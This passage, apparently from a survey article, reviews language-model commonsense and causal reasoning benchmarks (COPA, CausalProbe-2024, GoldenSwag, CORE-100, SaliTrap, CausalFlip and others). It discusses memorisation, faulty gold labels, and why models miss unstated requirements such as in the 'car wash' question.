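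The team attributes the fall from 0.93 to 0.54 largely to memorisation of the old graph, Asia, but the Alzheimer's graph differs from it in other ways too. Five experts each drew a version of the Alzheimer's graph, and the final one kept every arrow that at least two of them had included. Their versions differed substantially, so an expert who had never seen the final graph would probably also score well below 1.00. Asia also contains some of the most frequently repeated causal facts in medicine, such as the link between smoking and lung cancer, so a model could score well on it from general knowledge even if it had never read the graph.

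The results for later models also suggest that novelty isn't the whole explanation. The team tested GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, which had training data from after the new graphs came out. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as the older GPT-4, slightly better on the Alzheimer's graph and slightly worse on one about COVID-19. The team suggests that a graph from a single paper appears too rarely in training text for a model to memorise. This is plausible, but it means the publication date alone didn't determine the score. A cleaner experiment would present the facts in the Asia graph under another name, or build a new graph entirely from textbook facts, to test which change lowers the score.

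### Questions from news after the cutoff

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to COPA-style questions. They distinguish retrieving causal knowledge a model already has (level 1) from deducing causal knowledge that is new to it (level 2), and suspected that models manage only the first. Their benchmark, CausalProbe-2024, draws on BBC and *Guardian* articles published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. These articles are newer than the training data of the four models they tested, which ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

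GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions, 3,461 in an easy version and 3,461 in a hard one. For the hard version, it summarised an article, extracted pairs of causes and effects, made up some false pairs, and turned the true and false pairs into multiple-choice questions. Unlike COPA, the benchmark supplies a background passage with each question.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
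|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (2011) | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE (2022) | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet (2024) | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe-2024, easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe-2024, hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

The CausalNet in this table is a set of 1,000 questions written by ChatGPT, unrelated to the word network of the same name. Chi and colleagues write that accuracy falls steadily as the material gets newer, and conclude that the models had relied on remembered causes. Their table doesn't fully support this, because three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE. The way a test's questions are written seems to affect accuracy at least as much as their age.

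The new questions are also harder for people. Seventeen volunteers with a master's degree or higher averaged 87% on 20 of the hard questions, compared with about 99% for people on COPA. Difficulty and faulty questions could therefore explain a drop of about 12 points, but Claude 3 Opus fell by 30. The 13 who qualified then checked a sample of 260 hard questions, with three people answering each, and the team kept the 232 that at least two of the three got right. Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on those, so faulty questions explain only a small part of its low score.

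To further check that the questions were fresh, Chi and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 2 and Llama 3 assigned to the least expected words in each test. The method assumes that a text from the training data contains few words to which the model assigns very low probability. The least expected words in CausalProbe-2024 were less improbable than those in COPA, which suggests by this reasoning that the new questions were more familiar to the models. Chi and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that they were less familiar. The figures are probably due to GPT-3.5's predictable prose, and the case for freshness rests on the dates of the articles.

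The argument is good but limited. A model can't have memorised an article that didn't exist when it was trained, but the paper acknowledges that it may have read about similar events. A low score on recent news is also ambiguous, because a model may reason well but lack a fact that only the newspaper contained.

CRAB, Romanou and colleagues' set of news events with graded causal ratings, makes it possible to compare old and new items within a single test, which avoids differences in how builders write their questions. Feng and colleagues report that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on CRAB's events after January 2022 than on its earlier ones. This is better evidence than the gap between COPA and CausalProbe-2024 that familiarity raises scores, though it can't show whether the models relied on memorised accounts of an event or on ordinary background knowledge about it.

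Tests of this kind also go out of date. A model whose training data runs past April 2024 may have been trained on the articles behind CausalProbe-2024, and the questions are now public too. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend building new graphs from each year's research papers.

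## 2024 to 2025: near-perfect scores and a second look at the labels

By 2024, language models could answer nearly all of COPA's questions correctly. That year, Roemmele and Gordon tested eleven open models on its 500 test questions. They did not fine-tune the models, but showed them four solved questions from the development set before each test question. The best model, Meta's LLaMA2-70B, got 488 right, or 97.6%. The highest published score seems to be the 99.1% that Chi and colleagues report for Claude 3 Opus. On the test set, that would be 495.5 correct answers, so the figure presumably covers all thousand COPA questions or averages several runs.

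### Twelve mistakes in 500 questions

A model's score on 500 COPA questions estimates how it would do on all the questions that might have been written for COPA in the same style. At 97.6%, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.976 × 0.024 / 500), or 0.68 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 96.3% to 98.9%.

Another model that missed 5 questions instead of 12 would score 99.0%. If the two models missed different questions, the randomization test that COPA's team supplies would give a p-value of 0.14, too high to conclude that the second model is better. If the second model's 5 mistakes were all among the first model's 12, the p-value would be 0.016. The two accuracies are the same in both cases, so near the ceiling, published scores alone are not enough to tell which of two models is better.

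Doubtful labels make this worse. Han and Wang's relabelling of the test questions implied that two people would disagree on about 4% of them, or 20 questions, which is more than LLaMA2-70B got wrong. If just 5 of the 500 gold labels are mistaken, a perfect reasoner would score 99.0%, while a model that has learned the published answers, mistakes included, and gets 3 other questions wrong would score 99.4%. The best system in 2012 missed 173 questions, so 5 bad labels would have been a small part of its errors, but they could now account for most of a strong model's errors.

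### Models as question writers

Roemmele and Gordon then had the eleven models write questions. Each prompt showed three COPA questions of one type, either cause or effect, and the model continued with a new premise, a more plausible alternative and a less plausible one. Each model received 1,000 prompts. A program removed malformed questions and any whose words all came from a single COPA question, and at least 97.6% of each model's output passed.

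To check the models' consistency, the team first shuffled the two alternatives of each question and asked the model that wrote it to choose the correct one. LLaMA2-70B picked the alternative it had written as the correct answer 86% of the time, while the two weakest models did little better than guessing.

A model can answer a bad question consistently, so people then checked 300 questions from each model, 3,300 in all, in two stages. First, an in-house expert saw which alternative the model had marked as correct and decided whether it was the more plausible one; 1,033 questions passed. Two online workers then answered each of those questions without knowing which alternative was marked, and a question counted as valid only if both chose the marked one. This left 914. Cohen's kappa between the workers was 0.79, compared with the 0.965 that COPA's organisers reported for the original questions.

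| Model | COPA test accuracy | Chose its own intended answer | Own questions judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 97.6% | 85.8% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 93.8% | 77.7% | 31.0% |
| Phi-2 | 90.2% | 82.8% | 44.0% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 85.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% |
| MPT-30B | 84.8% | 70.1% | 30.0% |
| Falcon-40B | 84.4% | 73.3% | 34.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 82.6% | 67.3% | 19.7% |
| MPT-7B | 65.6% | 60.2% | 22.3% |
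| BLOOM-176B | 57.6% | 58.8% | 22.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 53.8% | 50.5% | 11.3% |
| BLOOM-7B | 53.2% | 51.2% | 10.0% |

Most of the names include the model's size in billions of parameters, but size is a poor predictor of scores here. Phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters, but Microsoft trained it on text chosen or generated to be rich in commonsense knowledge, and it beat BLOOM-176B by 33 points.

The rank correlation between COPA accuracy and a model's agreement with itself is 0.97. Some of this is due to the shared format, because the models answered their own questions in the same format as COPA's, and a model that can't handle the format will do badly on both. The correlation with validity, 0.87, doesn't have this problem because people judged validity. But much of it comes from the weak models, which do badly on both measures. Among the six models above 84% on COPA, the rank correlation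 with validity is only 0.43, though six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

LLaMA2-70B chose the intended answer on 98.6% of its own valid questions and on 86% of all the questions it wrote. If fewer than half of its questions were valid, it must also have chosen the intended answer on roughly three quarters of those that people rejected. In one rejected question, from Falcon-40B, a man stubs his toe and the alternatives are that he flinched and that he winced. No reader could tell which is right, but the model that wrote such a question may still favour one answer consistently. Agreement on questions like this is evidence of a stable habit and gives little evidence of causal reasoning.

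The experiment's most useful result is that leaked answers alone can't explain LLaMA2-70B's COPA score. The tests of recalled graphs and benchmarks had made memorisation a serious worry. But the valid questions were new, so no model could have seen their answers in training, and LLaMA2-70B still got 98.6% of them right. Ten of the eleven models scored 1 to 11 points higher on them than on COPA, and the models ranked in much the same order on both.

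The new questions were easier, though, because three people had already agreed on the answer to each and models tend to write about the most common situations. One of COPA's original authors also reviewed the valid questions and marked those good enough to add to the benchmark. About 62% of LLaMA2-70B's valid questions passed, or 29% of everything people checked from that model. One rejected question asked why a woman was arrested, and its wrong alternative was that she was a zombie. Another asked what happened after students cleaned a beach, and its answer was that the beach was clean.

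These results suggest that models which choose well between two causes also write better questions about causes. They don't show that a specific ability to reason about causes explains both. A generally more capable model would do better at both tasks, and Roemmele and Gordon didn't include an unrelated test that could separate the two explanations.

### Rating each answer on its own

In 2024, Palta and colleagues used graded ratings to audit the labels of Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, which crowd workers had written in 2018 and 2019. They argued that everyday questions have several acceptable answers that differ in plausibility, so the correct option should be the one people find most plausible. This can be checked by having people rate each option without seeing the others. Nobody seems to have audited COPA's labels this way.

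The researchers took 125 questions from each test and split them into 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, one for each answer choice. Five people rated each pair as 1 (impossible), 2 (technically possible), 3 (plausible), 4 (likely) or 5 (very likely), for a total of 5,000 ratings. No one rated two answers to the same question. In one question, Ash retakes a failed test and makes up for the failure, and the answers describe how Ash will feel. "Proud" had the highest average rating, 4.8, but it isn't the gold label. "Relieved" averaged 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6.

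In each test, the top-rated answer differed from the gold label on 28 of the 125 questions (22.4%). Some of these mismatches must be noise, so 22.4% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of wrong labels. Each average rests on five people, different people rated different answers, and they didn't agree closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for Social IQa and 0.64 for CommonsenseQA). When the team showed other people the whole question with all its options, the majority chose the gold label more than 87% of the time. By that measure, at most about one label in eight is in doubt.

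The team then compared people and nine language models on the flagged and unflagged questions. The models' prompts included ten questions from each test as worked examples, which left 115.

| Share matching the gold label | Social IQa, flagged | Social IQa, others | CommonsenseQA, flagged | CommonsenseQA, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
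| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-4 trailed people by 3.1 points on CommonsenseQA overall. The flagged questions account for about 2.6 of those points, and GPT-4 was level with people on the others. On Social IQa, the flagged questions account for about half of a 7.4-point gap. These splits are rough because only 26 or 27 questions in each test are flagged, and GPT-4's deficit on them is four or five questions in one test and three in the other.

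Such questions can decide how models rank. Two other models, Yi 34B and the smaller Yi 9B, tied on Social IQa with 100 of 115 right. On the 89 unflagged questions, Yi 34B got 84 right, exactly the human rate, and Yi 9B got 81. On the 26 flagged ones, Yi 9B got 19 and Yi 34B got 16. Yi 34B may well be better at this task, but its three-question lead disappeared when the doubtful questions were counted.

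The researchers read all the flagged questions to find out what was wrong with them. The commonest faults were ambiguity and a mismatch between the question and its options:

- A question is ambiguous if the reader has to assume something to answer it. After Robin changes a messy Aubrey into clean clothes, whether Robin is "a kind caretaker" or "a reliable friend" depends on how the two know each other.
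- Some options can't answer the question at all. One CommonsenseQA item asks in which regions of a town a person would have found a dime store, and offers "old movie" and "past".
- Some questions don't make sense. A flower grows tall to compete for sunlight, and the reader has to say what "its neighbor" did, though the question mentions no neighbour.
- Some have no good option. Skylar goes back to check the stove, and the things she might need to do beforehand are "anxious", "good" and having turned on the toaster.

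The researchers also checked an equal number of unflagged questions and found nothing wrong with most of them, so the method finds bad questions reasonably well. Checking 250 questions cost $1,052. At that rate, checking all 37,588 questions in Social IQa would cost well over $100,000. The raters all lived in the United States and had degrees, so the ratings leave out people who would find a different answer obvious.

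### HellaSwag cut to a seventh of its size

To save money, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet audit all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set, the part that most people use for testing. The audit appears in *What the HellaSwag?*, an earlier version of their study of answering without the question.

| Claude's verdict | All questions | From video captions | From WikiHow |
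|---|---|---|---|
| Gold answer is wrong | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Another ending is just as good | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| No ending makes sense | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |

Claude knew which ending was marked correct, which probably made it less likely to object, so 3.7% may be too low. The second row matters more because HellaSwag marks a model wrong for picking an ending that is as good as the official one. Every model's accuracy rose when the team accepted those endings too. Edwin Chen separately checked 300 questions in 2023 and found errors in 36% of them.

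The length of the endings was another cue. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, answered 72% of questions correctly when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was. The team scored the smaller models by the average probability of the words in each ending, and this average tends to rise with length.

The team removed every question with one of these faults. They also removed questions whose endings differed too much in length and questions that at least seven of ten models could answer without the question text. They published the remaining 1,525 questions, 15.2% of the original set, as GoldenSwag. The large models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, and the small models scored lower. Small models scored below chance on GoldenSwag when they weren't given the question text.

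That last result is partly a product of the filter, which removed the questions that models answered without the text. The large models' gain may also be partly a product of filtering, because Claude discarded questions whose labels it disagreed with, and other large models probably disagree with many of the same labels. An audit by a model can find faults at low cost, but it also biases the test towards that model's judgments, much as HellaSwag's original filter tied the benchmark's difficulty to BERT.

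Ernest Davis's 2023 survey of 139 commonsense benchmarks, over a hundred of them text-based, describes poor-quality individual questions as a common problem, as Chizhov and colleagues note.

### How much common sense people share

Fixing a faulty question assumes that it has a right answer. In 2024, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania questioned that assumption by measuring how far people agree on what is obvious. Their laboratory, CSSLab, describes the study in *Commonsensicality a novel approach to thinking about common sense and measuring it*. The 2,046 participants each rated 50 claims from a set of 4,407, saying whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would.

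Plain factual claims about the physical world came closest to being common sense. Age and gender made no real difference, according to the paper's abstract in National Affairs' *Who knows*. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people's estimates of how many others share a belief were almost exactly right on average for technical claims but systematically too high for religious beliefs.

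To measure common sense in a population, Whiting and Watts looked for a fraction P of people who all agreed on every claim in a fraction Q of the collection. They found that such groups always included few people or agreed on few claims. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense may be "uniquely their own".

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The definition is very strict, since a single dissent excludes a person or a claim. If each person independently had a 90% chance of accepting each claim, a group of 20 would all accept only 12% of the claims. Even careless clicking would make common sense look rare by this measure. The analysis also needed about nine million answers to cover everyone's opinion on every claim. People had given 1.1% of these, and a statistical model predicted the rest.

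The finding about physical claims is reassuring for COPA, because nearly everybody accepts that hammers are heavy and that tipped bottles spill. It is less reassuring for Social IQa, where a typical question asks how somebody will feel.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to score 35 models without any gold labels. A model's consensus score is the share of claims on which its own opinion matches the human majority's, and its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicts that majority. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two:

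commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A model that agrees with the majority on 70% of claims and correctly predicts the majority's view on 90% scores √(0.7 × 0.9), or 79%. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3%, higher than 64.5% of the people. GPT-4 scored 80.6%, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. Claude 3 Opus, which had a near-perfect score on COPA, scored higher than only about a third of the people.

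The researchers also treated a model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would agree. They scored each claim by how widely that population shared it and compared the scores with those from real people. The correlation between the two sets of scores was at most 0.43, while the internal reliability of the human scores was 0.60.

These results don't mean that Claude 3 Opus knows less about the world than most people do, because many of the claims are sayings or opinions. For example, 12 of 21 raters agreed that eighty percent of success is showing up. Claude disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Both answers seem sensible, but Claude lost the consensus point for disagreeing with the majority. If two of the 12 had changed their minds, it would have gained that point and lost the one for awareness.

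### One gold label or a spread of human answers

A single gold label makes a model's score easy to compute and understand, as Palta and colleagues acknowledge. It also loses nothing on questions like the one about the broken toe, where almost everyone gives the same answer. And it allows an answer to count as correct when most people are wrong, whereas a benchmark that rewards matching the public would reward popular mistakes about medicine as much as true beliefs.

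Recording a spread of answers is most useful where readers differ. If 55% of people would say that Ash feels proud and 45% that Ash feels relieved, a single label counts nearly half of them as wrong, and a model that chooses "relieved" gets the same score as one that chooses an absurd answer. Graded judgements can separate the two errors. Palta and colleagues had the models rate each answer on the same five-point scale as people, and GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.71 on Social IQa and 0.78 on CommonsenseQA. LLaMA-2 7B's correlations were only 0.26 and 0.18, although it matched 64% of the gold labels on both tests, so the ratings revealed a weakness that was partly hidden in its accuracy scores.

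Measuring the spread of people's answers is much more expensive. If opinion on a question is evenly split, estimating the split to within 5 points either way takes about 385 people. At the 12 cents per answer that Roemmele and Gordon paid, that would cost about $23,000 for COPA's 500 test questions, compared with $120 for two answers to each. The result would also describe only the population sampled. Palta and colleagues' raters might give a different spread from Whiting and Watts's, and readers in Nairobi or Jakarta might differ from both.

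In *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) tried to keep the multiple-choice format while allowing for several good answers. In their example, a fox that walks from the city into the forest may be looking for its natural habitat or for shelter. They had GPT-4o mini write several plausible and implausible answers to each of 4,999 CommonsenseQA questions. A program then joined the answers in pairs to make options such as "local events AND social venues" or "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks".

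LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 72.2% on the original CommonsenseQA but only 13.9% on the "neither" questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It apparently kept choosing plausible answers as if the word "neither" weren't there, which is a failure to handle negation more than a gap in commonsense knowledge. Two people checked a sample of the underlying answers and found that only 73.6% of the "neither" labels were correct. After training on the benchmark, the same model had an F1 score of 89.5. If the faulty labels stayed in the test, it must have learned to reproduce many of them.

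Builders can let other researchers decide how to handle disagreement by publishing every vote along with the gold label. Those researchers can then score models against the majority, against the full spread of votes, or only on the questions that nobody disputed. This adds little cost because the builders have already paid for the votes. HeadlineCause's builders did part of this, while COPA's replaced the questions on which their raters disagreed.

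## 2026: unstated requirements, flipped questions and open answers

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user posted a question he had put to four chat assistants. He wanted to wash his car, the car wash was 50 metres away, and he asked whether he should walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The question spread on social media, and within four days the company Opper AI had tried it on 53 models. Only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

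COPA's questions state the deciding fact, such as the dropped hammer, but the car wash question doesn't mention where the car has to be. The implicit causal relation is that a car left at home stays dirty. The reader has to think of this unaided, even though the short distance suggests that the choice is about convenience.

### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, turned the question into an experiment on seven open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own computers. They could therefore see how probable each answer was, as well as which one came out on top. They added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word:

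s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

A score of zero means the two answers are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a score of +2.2 means walking is about nine times as probable as driving, and −2.4 means driving is about eleven times as probable as walking.

The team asked, in six wordings, whether to walk or drive to a car wash roughly 100 metres away. Six of the seven models favoured walking in every wording, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, with an average of −2.4.

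They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop at the same distances. The coffee shop score should start positive and fall as the distance grows, because walking makes sense for a short trip and driving for a long one. The car wash score should be negative at every distance if the model treats the car's presence as a requirement.

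| Model | Coffee shop score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which driving to the car wash wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
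| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

In every model, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee shop score did (correlations of 0.80 to 0.97), but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues concluded that the requirement influences the decision but doesn't determine it. The models seem to treat the requirement as one factor to weigh against a short distance, when it should rule out walking altogether.

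A single correct answer can therefore be misleading. Replacing the coffee shop with the car wash lowered Qwen3-4B's score for walking four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B's, yet Qwen3-4B still favoured walking at 800 metres. GPT-OSS-120B got the question right because it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The comparison is rough because some models give much more extreme probabilities than others.

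The six models' positive car wash scores at short distances are stronger evidence against them than the similar shapes of the curves. Any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly, and someone who knew that the car had to be there might still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres.

The models also had to answer straight away, with no chance to reason. Qwen3.5-27B favoured walking in all six wordings, but in a wider test by the same team, where models wrote out their answers, it was right 78% of the time on questions of this type.

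The team repeated the experiment with a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. Over the three scenarios, the six models got 9 of 108 questions right. The label for the tyre shop is doubtful, though, because the speaker has a flat tyre and the answer marked correct is to drive. Elsewhere, the paper uses driving on a flat tyre as its example of an action whose preconditions aren't met.

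### Taking the requirement away

A model that recommends driving to the car wash may have worked out that the car must be there, or it may just favour driving. Changing the purpose of the trip to buying a gift card helps tell these apart, because walking is then fine. Li and colleagues used this idea to build CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios. Each has one version with an unstated requirement and another in which a small edit removes it, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry.

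Claude drafted the texts, and people decided the labels. Five trained raters judged each version, and a scenario stayed only if at least four of them agreed on the action and the edit reversed their choice. Two other people had to confirm that the edit changed only the intended fact. Of 141 candidates, 100 entered the set. The rejected ones include A1-001, the identifier of a car wash question in the team's larger collection, so a version of the original question apparently failed the check.

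The main score is selectivity:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the probability that a model chooses the action the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and p_R is the probability that it chooses the same action after the edit. A program that always recommends driving has a p_A and p_R of 1, so its selectivity is zero. Li and colleagues tested ten models in July 2026, with seven answers to each question. The table shows eight of the models.

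| Model | Requirement applies, all 100 scenarios (p_A) | Requirement applies, 16 scenarios of the car wash type | Requirement removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 96% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 100% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 96% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 69% | 23% | 0.71 |
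| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 47% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 28% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | not given | 10% | 0.87 |

By July 2026, some leading models answered every question of the car wash type correctly, while GPT-5.4 missed more than half. GPT-5.4's score of 47% has a standard error of about 12 points because there were only 16 such scenarios. The team left reasoning settings at each provider's default and didn't test whether more reasoning would help. The viral question was five months old by then, so some models may have been trained on it. The test predates the models released in autumn 2026, so it doesn't show how today's flagship models answer.

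All ten models applied a requirement that didn't exist more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the questions with a requirement and fourth when both versions counted. Selectivity gives the two errors the same weight, although missing a real requirement is more serious. Somebody who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the card, but somebody who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed.

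### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

A model may recommend walking because it lacks the fact that the car has to be there, or because it has the fact but doesn't apply it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested six prompts, with 20 trials each, to find out what would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer correctly.

| Added to the question | Recommended driving |
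|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role, and facts about the user, including that the car is parked in the driveway | 6 of 20 |
| The role, and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 of 20 |
| The role, the facts and the instruction | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background | 20 of 20 |

The instruction to set out the task contains nothing about cars. The model described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct answers and about the person in all three wrong ones. It also corrected nearly all its wrong answers to the bare question when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Because that follow-up points to the unstated requirement, the corrections show only that the model can recognize the requirement when given a hint.

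These are small samples from one model and one question. With 17 successes in 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The question is also a poor guide to a model's wider ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it 20 times out of 20 but answered 69% of the car wash type questions in CORE-100 correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B passed it in all six wordings but answered only 48% of them correctly.

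In the follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same instruction and got 100 correct answers out of 100. When the instruction was part of the 60-line prompt of a commercial interview-coaching product, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. That prompt also told the model to lead with specifics. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash. A language model writes one word after another, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. None of the three conditions tested the question alone, so the newer model might have answered correctly without any instruction.

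*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, by Wu, Xue and colleagues, tests for this kind of failure on a larger scale. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, published in July 2026, has 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, padded with numbers that invite a calculation. Examples include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water and paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and refused to go ahead 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7 8.8%.

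Wu and colleagues make clear that these scores don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. During construction, a strong model attempted each candidate question, and a program kept the questions the model got wrong and rewrote those it got right. Other language models checked that the requests were impossible.

Models often mentioned the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44.0% of the questions. Wu and colleagues report that it complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the trap, but their denominator leaves out the questions on which it recognised the trap and refused. Including those lowers the figure to roughly 60%.

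For four of the models, the team took every case in which the model had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the relevant fact on its own. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time, and the team concluded that the failures come from suppressed knowledge. But the models had already mentioned the problem in these cases, so it isn't surprising that they knew the fact. The team didn't ask again about the cases in which a model never noticed anything wrong, which made up 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's.

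Wu and colleagues also found that a general warning or an instruction to check feasibility improved scores, but every question in SaliTrap contains a trap, so a model that became suspicious of all requests would improve too. Li and colleagues' paired questions can detect such indiscriminate suspicion. They tried three similar instructions on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably raised selectivity, by 0.04. One of the instructions, which resembles Jo's, was to break the goal into the steps or resources it needs. It had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had little room to improve, and GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with it.

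Some of this evidence can't distinguish missing knowledge from unused knowledge. When Li and colleagues added a clause spelling out the requirement, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. The clause would have helped a model that lacked the fact as much as one that had failed to use it. Jo's instruction is better evidence because it raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 17 without supplying any facts about cars. Unused knowledge is therefore the more likely explanation for the failures on the car wash question. Nobody has run the test that would settle whether models lacked the relevant knowledge for the traps they never identified.

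A model can therefore score 99% on COPA and still fail the car wash question. COPA tests whether a model can use a fact when the question points to it. One could object that people call knowledge common sense because it comes to mind without a reminder, so knowledge that a model uses only when a question points to it falls short of common sense.

### Questions with flipped answers

Other recent tests are also designed to stop models from answering by association, as COPA's closely related wrong alternatives were. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses pairs of similar questions about the same three events, with opposite answers. In one pair, the questions are whether an increase in umbrella sales will cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon will increase both umbrella sales and traffic jams (yes).

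If the first wording always had the answer "no", a model could learn to answer from the wording alone. Half of the pairs therefore use events with a different causal structure. For example, typing practice increases typing speed during a city's budget week, but the budget week increases neither practice nor speed, so the answers are reversed. The benchmark covers events with a shared cause, causal chains and events with a shared effect.

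One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. A program that copied the answer of the most similar training question would get nearly every test question wrong. Wang and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B in three ways and tested each version on 1,000 questions per structure.

| Training | Shared cause | Chain | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
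| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Answers with written reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

They took the low scores after answer-only training as a sign that the model was matching similar questions. Matching should have pushed the scores well below 50%, but they stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the model seems to have learned very little from the answers alone.

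The high scores are also hard to interpret. The reasoning in the training data was a standard sentence for each causal structure, such as one stating that no causal path leads from X to Y. The model had to work out which structure the events fitted, and association may be enough for that. Monsoons are obviously connected with umbrellas and traffic, while a budget week is unrelated to typing, so a program that only checked whether the third event was related to the other two could answer all four of these questions. Adding an irrelevant passage before the reasoning lowered accuracy by 16 points on average for the model with written reasoning and by 9 for the last version in the table.

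CausalFlip's builders derived its labels from the causal graph they assigned to each set of events, and they don't report having people answer the questions. The graph for monsoons and umbrellas is clear enough without that check, but a reader can't tell how many of the others are. Wang and colleagues tested only models of about 3 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the questions are difficult for large current models.

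### Causal graphs written by a model

*Com²* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also starts from causal graphs, but a language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote both the graphs and the questions. It first proposed events and extended each into a chain of five events, each causing the next. Further prompts altered the chains, either by adding an unexpected event that breaks the chain (an intervention) or by changing how the opening event turns out (a counterfactual). GPT-4o mini then wrote questions about the end of each chain, with 500 questions for each of five types.

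| Type of question | GPT-4o mini, the question writer | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term outcome of an event | 83.2% | 80.6% | 68.2% |
| How to prevent a bad outcome | 62.5% | 66.4% | 27.2% |
| Outcome, with a wrong option from a chain that drifts off course | 49.2% | 48.4% | 35.6% |
| Outcome after an intervention | 31.4% | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| Outcome in a counterfactual | 71.2% | 68.8% | 47.2% |

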